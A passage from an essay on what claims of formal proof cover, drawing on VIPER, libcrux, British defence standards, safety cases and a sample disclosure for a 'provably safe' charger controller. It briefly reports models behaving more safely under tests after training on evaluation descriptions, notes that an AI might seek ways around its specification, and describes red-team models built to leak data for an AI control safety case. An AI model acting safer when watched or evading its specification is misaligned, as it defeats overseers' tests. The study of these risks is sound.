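If none of the four failures has happened, the proof applies and the probability of harm is at most b. Adding the probability of each failure covers all the other cases, even if the failures are related. With made-up figures, the sum is:

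| Source of risk | Probability |
|---|---|
| Harm within the proved limit | 0.000001 |
| The specification omits the harm | 0.01 |
| The world model is wrong | 0.02 |
| The artifact differs from the model | 0.005 |
| The checker errs | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.035101 |

The total risk is about 3.5%, and the proved limit accounts for less than 0.003% of that total. Proving a limit a thousand times lower would leave the total at about 3.5%, while halving the chance of a wrong world model would lower it to 2.5%. Advertising this system as having a one-in-a-million risk would understate the risk by a factor of about 35,000.

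The proof could still be very valuable. If the same system without a proof had a 20% chance of a dangerous fault in its code, and the risks from gaps in the specification, world model and artifact stayed the same, the total risk would be 23.5%, and the proof would remove about 85% of it.

The sum is an upper limit on the risk. In ordinary use the real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident, but an adversary who searches for the mistake and exploits it could bring the risk much closer to the limit. Omohundro's argument about stronger adversaries therefore also supports putting more effort into the assumptions.

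### Where the comparison with chips and code fails

In some ways the earlier record makes provably safe AI look easier than it is. VIPER's designers knew what each block of the chip was for, but nobody designs the individual weights of a neural network. Most of the earlier specifications described what happens inside computers or the messages between them, which Barwise thought much easier to model than a computer's users and surroundings. Developers also retrain AI models, and each new version may need a new proof. A capable AI system might also look for ways around its specification, which a faulty adder does not do.

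In other ways the record is too discouraging. Cohn stopped work on VIPER partly because she had limited resources, and AI could now do much of that work cheaply. CompCert is useful only if it can compile nearly any C program, whereas a gatekeeper may reject any plan it cannot check. Even a gatekeeper that rejects most plans can be useful if a safe alternative is available. Fetzer objected to promises of certainty about a physical machine, but guaranteed safe AI does not have to promise that, because it also allows for a limit on the probability of harm.

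The alternatives to proof may also be weaker for AI. VIPER's customers could have bought an ordinary processor with a long record of use, and a processor does not behave better during a test. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained AI models on descriptions of evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that a model trained on information about a test can look safer than it is.

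## What should a claim of proof disclose?

Neither VIPER's advertisements nor libcrux's status file stated how much the proofs covered. In both disputes, the critics proposed rules that would have required this disclosure. Some military, aviation and security standards contain similar rules, usually as part of broader requirements for evidence.

### The critics' rules

Cohn did not object to the word "verified", but she wanted anyone who used it to state:

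- how detailed the models were, as in "verified at the major-state level"
- which features of the system the specification left out
- what the proof assumed about how the system starts and runs

VIPER's buyers would have learned from the first rule that the finished proof stopped at the major-state machine and did not cover the arithmetic. They would have learned from the second that the specification ignored resets and time-outs, and from the third that Cohn's results about the block model depended on conditions at the start of each instruction. For example, the time-out counter had to be below its maximum, and there had to be no error signal. A formal theorem states such conditions openly, because it has the form "if these things hold, then this follows", but Cohn worried that they would disappear when someone summarised the theorem for a brochure.

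These rules work only if the authors know what they have left out. The WPA2 proof left out key installation, and its authors had not noticed that it mattered. Listing everything the model contains is safer, because other people can compare the list with the system and notice what is missing.

Kobeissi is more concerned with keeping a claim accurate as the code changes. He wants projects to document their verification boundary, run their proofs automatically at every build and say clearly what the proofs cover.

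Running the proofs would have caught the most errors. Symbolic Software traces the wrong decompression constant to August 2024 and the false lemma to March 2025, so the constant had survived for 18 months and the lemma for almost 11 when Kobeissi published them. A full check would probably have exposed both much sooner, and the lemma on the day an engineer added it. Running slow proofs at every change takes a lot of computing time, but a project can run them overnight and generate its status file from the results. That file would have listed the lemma's module as admitted instead of proved.

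Documenting which code the proofs covered would have let reviewers see that the overflowing counter in hpke-rs was unverified, although it would not have fixed the bug. A clear statement of scope would have ruled out the early, unqualified claim that the ML-KEM package was formally verified. None of these practices would have caught the wrong axiom in ML-DSA, because a proof checker accepts axioms without proof, so projects also need to publish their axioms and test them against real processors where they can.

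Bhargavan accepted part of this. In his reply of February 2026, he said that Cryspen was revising its documentation and advised anyone considering libcrux to ask the developers whether it was mature enough. That is sensible advice for a company choosing a library, but most people who rely on libcrux through Signal have never heard of it, so the information has to be public.

*Verification is Engineering* (2020), a talk from Galois, a company that does verification work, lists questions that customers should always ask. One is how to maintain the proof, since a proof about last year's code may not apply to this year's.

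### A standard that required proof

Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose laboratory had designed VIPER, tried to make proof compulsory. In April 1989 a minister told parliament that consultation would decide whether a planned standard for safety-critical software, Defence Standard 00-55, would require formal methods (Hansard, 1989). The draft published that May required formal specification and formal verification. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) reports that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. The ministry issued the standard in interim form in April 1991, three months after Charter sued over VIPER.

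The standard, as quoted by MacKenzie, defined two kinds of argument. A Formal Proof is the step-by-step kind Fetzer had in mind. A Rigorous Argument is mathematical reasoning of the kind scientists submit for peer review. The standard allowed a Rigorous Argument as a lower level of assurance, but called it "no substitute" for a Formal Proof. By these definitions, Cohn had a Formal Proof about the major-state machine, while Pygott had at most a Rigorous Argument about overflow. If RSRE had used such terms in 1987, its customers would have understood much better what they were buying.

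MacKenzie predicted that disputes would then move on to the rules of logic, such as the rule that everything follows from a contradiction, which some logicians reject. He expected companies with money at stake to fight over such rules in court. The disputes of 2026 were instead mostly about unchecked proofs and faulty checkers.

The first system built to the interim standard was SHOLIS, which advises a ship's crew on whether helicopters can operate safely. King, Hammond and colleagues report in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* that the project included about 150 proofs about the specification, which filled 500 pages, and about 9,000 smaller ones about the code. According to *SHOLIS Analysis*, a seminar summary of the project, testing found most of the faults, but the proofs about the specification found the most per day of work.

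Proof costs far more when it starts late. Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system, and Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code for it without a formal specification. The regulator then insisted on formal verification. Jones and Thomas say the analysis took four years and £7 million, and the team grew to more than 80 people. It was expensive largely because the team had to translate the written requirements into mathematics by hand.

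The full version of 00-55, published in 1997, kept the requirement for formal methods. In April 2005 the ministry declared it obsolete and expected a broader standard, 00-56, to provide guidance on software. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, explains that several attempts to write this guidance failed, while the obsolete standard remained one of the ministry's most downloaded. The ministry therefore revived 00-55, but the next issue recommended civil standards.

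One of those civil standards, IEC 61508, allows the most critical continuously running safety functions to fail at most once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Nobody can demonstrate that by testing one system. Yet the standard only recommends formal methods for such software, and Jones and Thomas blame major European companies for repeatedly blocking attempts to make them mandatory. Jones and Thomas are not neutral, since Thomas co-founded Praxis, which specialised in formal methods and worked on SHOLIS. Thomas also recalls a meeting at NATS, which runs Britain's air-traffic control, where someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always demand such strong evidence in future.

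### Certificates for aircraft and secure systems

Aviation standards allow proof without requiring it. The current main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. To do so, they must justify the soundness of their method and describe and justify every assumption. Anyone who relies on a proof for certification must therefore follow Cohn's third rule.

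Security evaluators have asked for proofs since 1983, when the US Department of Defense published criteria known as the Orange Book. As MacKenzie explains, its highest class required a mathematical proof that a system's design conformed to a formal model of security. The Orange Book's international successor, the Common Criteria, has seven levels of assurance. The highest, EAL7, requires a formal model of the security policy and a formal presentation of the design, but no proof about the code. seL4's proofs go further by covering the code.

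Each product evaluated under the Common Criteria has a "security target", a document that lists its claimed security functions and the assumptions about its operating environment. Buyers need to read it because the product's evaluation assurance level measures only how thoroughly evaluators examined the claims, so a product that claims very little can still reach a high level.

### Proof as part of a safety case

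An assurance case is a structured argument that joins proofs to tests and other evidence. The best-known kind is the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current issue of 00-56, requires contractors to provide one that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in a particular environment. The ministry adopted this approach in the 2000s. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (2005) discusses how difficult it was to write a software standard that sets goals instead of prescribing methods.

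A safety case for the self-driving car discussed earlier might start from the claim that the car will hit at most 1 in 10,000 obstacles. The proof about stopping distances would support that claim, and brake tests on dry and wet roads, sensor measurements and maintenance records would support the proof's assumptions. Under the ministry's standard, the evidence should be diverse, so that an error in one item does not compromise the whole argument. Diversity helps less when the whole argument depends on one item. If the sensors miss far more obstacles than the measurements suggest, the car will hit obstacles even if the proof about braking is flawless.

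The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that those who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

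Defenders reply that a good safety case includes a search for evidence against itself. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to use methods that can detect "counter-evidence", which indicates that a system might not meet its safety requirements. This answers the criticism in principle, but a contractor who wants to finish a project has little reason to search hard. An independent auditor, or anyone else who can repeat the checks, has more reason to do so.

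The standard also allows for machine learning. If engineers can't trace a safety requirement to a particular part of a trained system, they have to give other arguments that the system meets it. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, they have to work out whether the behaviour is part of the design or counter-evidence.

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for advanced AI. In January 2025 the British government's AI institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a sketch of one. It argues that an AI agent working inside a company would not leak sensitive data. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a red team builds models that try to leak data, so the method includes a search for counter-evidence. A proof could support one step of such an argument, such as the claim that a firewall blocks certain connections.

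*please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also calls for people who use AI to prove programs correct to publish how much more the proof costs than the program. Anyone planning defences against a dangerous AI system needs to know whether they can afford the proofs. The AI-written cryptographic proofs that cost $467 are a rare case of a published price.

### VIPER's advertisement, rewritten

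Charter's brochure promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". By the end of 1988, the evidence supported something more like this:

> VIPER has a formal specification of how each instruction changes the memory and registers, but it does not cover resets or time-outs. A machine-checked proof shows that an abstract description of the processor, called the major-state machine, satisfies the specification, but does not cover the arithmetic. Another machine-checked proof shows what each type of instruction does in a more detailed description, the block model, if no reset, error signal or time-out occurs. Nobody has proved that these results agree with the specification. The designers compared the logic gates with the block model by extensive simulation, but they have not proved that the simulation covered every case, and no proof covers the physical chip.

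If that is too long for a brochure, "formally specified, partly verified and extensively simulated" would also have been accurate.

The longer version still gives buyers no easy way to check the proofs. The code for the procedures that generated the block-model proofs filled dozens of pages, and Cohn noted that neither such procedures nor the long chains of steps they produce had been widely accepted as evidence. She intended her "proof deliverables" to solve this problem.

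### "Provably safe", rewritten

Suppose that a company advertises a "provably safe" AI system that controls all 100 battery chargers from the earlier example, on their shared 4,000-kilowatt line. The company has not proved anything about the AI system itself, but a small gatekeeper program sets a limit for each charger and keeps the sum of the limits at or below 3,900 kilowatts. The chargers are not perfectly accurate and may exceed their limits by up to 2%. Together they can therefore draw at most

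3,900 × 1.02 = 3,978 kilowatts

which is within the line's capacity. With made-up details, the company could disclose the following:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Property | Whatever the AI system requests, the chargers never draw more than 4,000 kilowatts in total |
| Model | The gatekeeper's Rust code, translated into Lean, and chargers that exceed their limits by at most 2% |
| Assumptions | Every request goes through the gatekeeper; a charger that confirms a lower limit has already reduced its draw; nothing else uses the line |
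| Evidence for the assumptions | In tests of 500 chargers, none exceeded its limit by more than 1.4%; engineers inspected the wiring |
| Unproved parts | The AI system, the translation from Rust, the compiler, the operating system, the network and the chargers' own software |
| Harms left out | Battery fires, batteries that are empty when someone needs them, and attacks on the chargers |
| Checker | Lean's official kernel and con-leche, with no admitted steps and a published list of axioms |
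| Who can repeat the check | Anyone can rerun the proof from the published files; only people with access to the chargers can repeat the tests |

The company can retrain the AI system without repeating the proof, because no step of the proof depends on how the system behaves. If the company buys a different model of charger, it has to repeat the tests.

The word "safe" does not appear in the table, and the company could replace its slogan with the first row. A company selling a general-purpose assistant would have to fill in that row with something narrower than "never harms anyone", such as "the assistant cannot open files outside one folder".

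Tokeneer, an experimental access-control system that Praxis built for the US National Security Agency, is a precedent for letting anyone repeat the check. The agency could not find any faults in the software. Jones and Thomas report that the agency later agreed to release the specification, design, tools and proofs so that outsiders could look for faults too.

A buyer can also enforce a precise claim. Praxis offered free warranties on some projects because it had agreed a formal specification with the client, so both sides could tell an error from a change of mind. For an air-traffic system serving London's airports, Praxis promised NATS that it would repair any major faults for free for five years, although the project cost more than the company's annual turnover.
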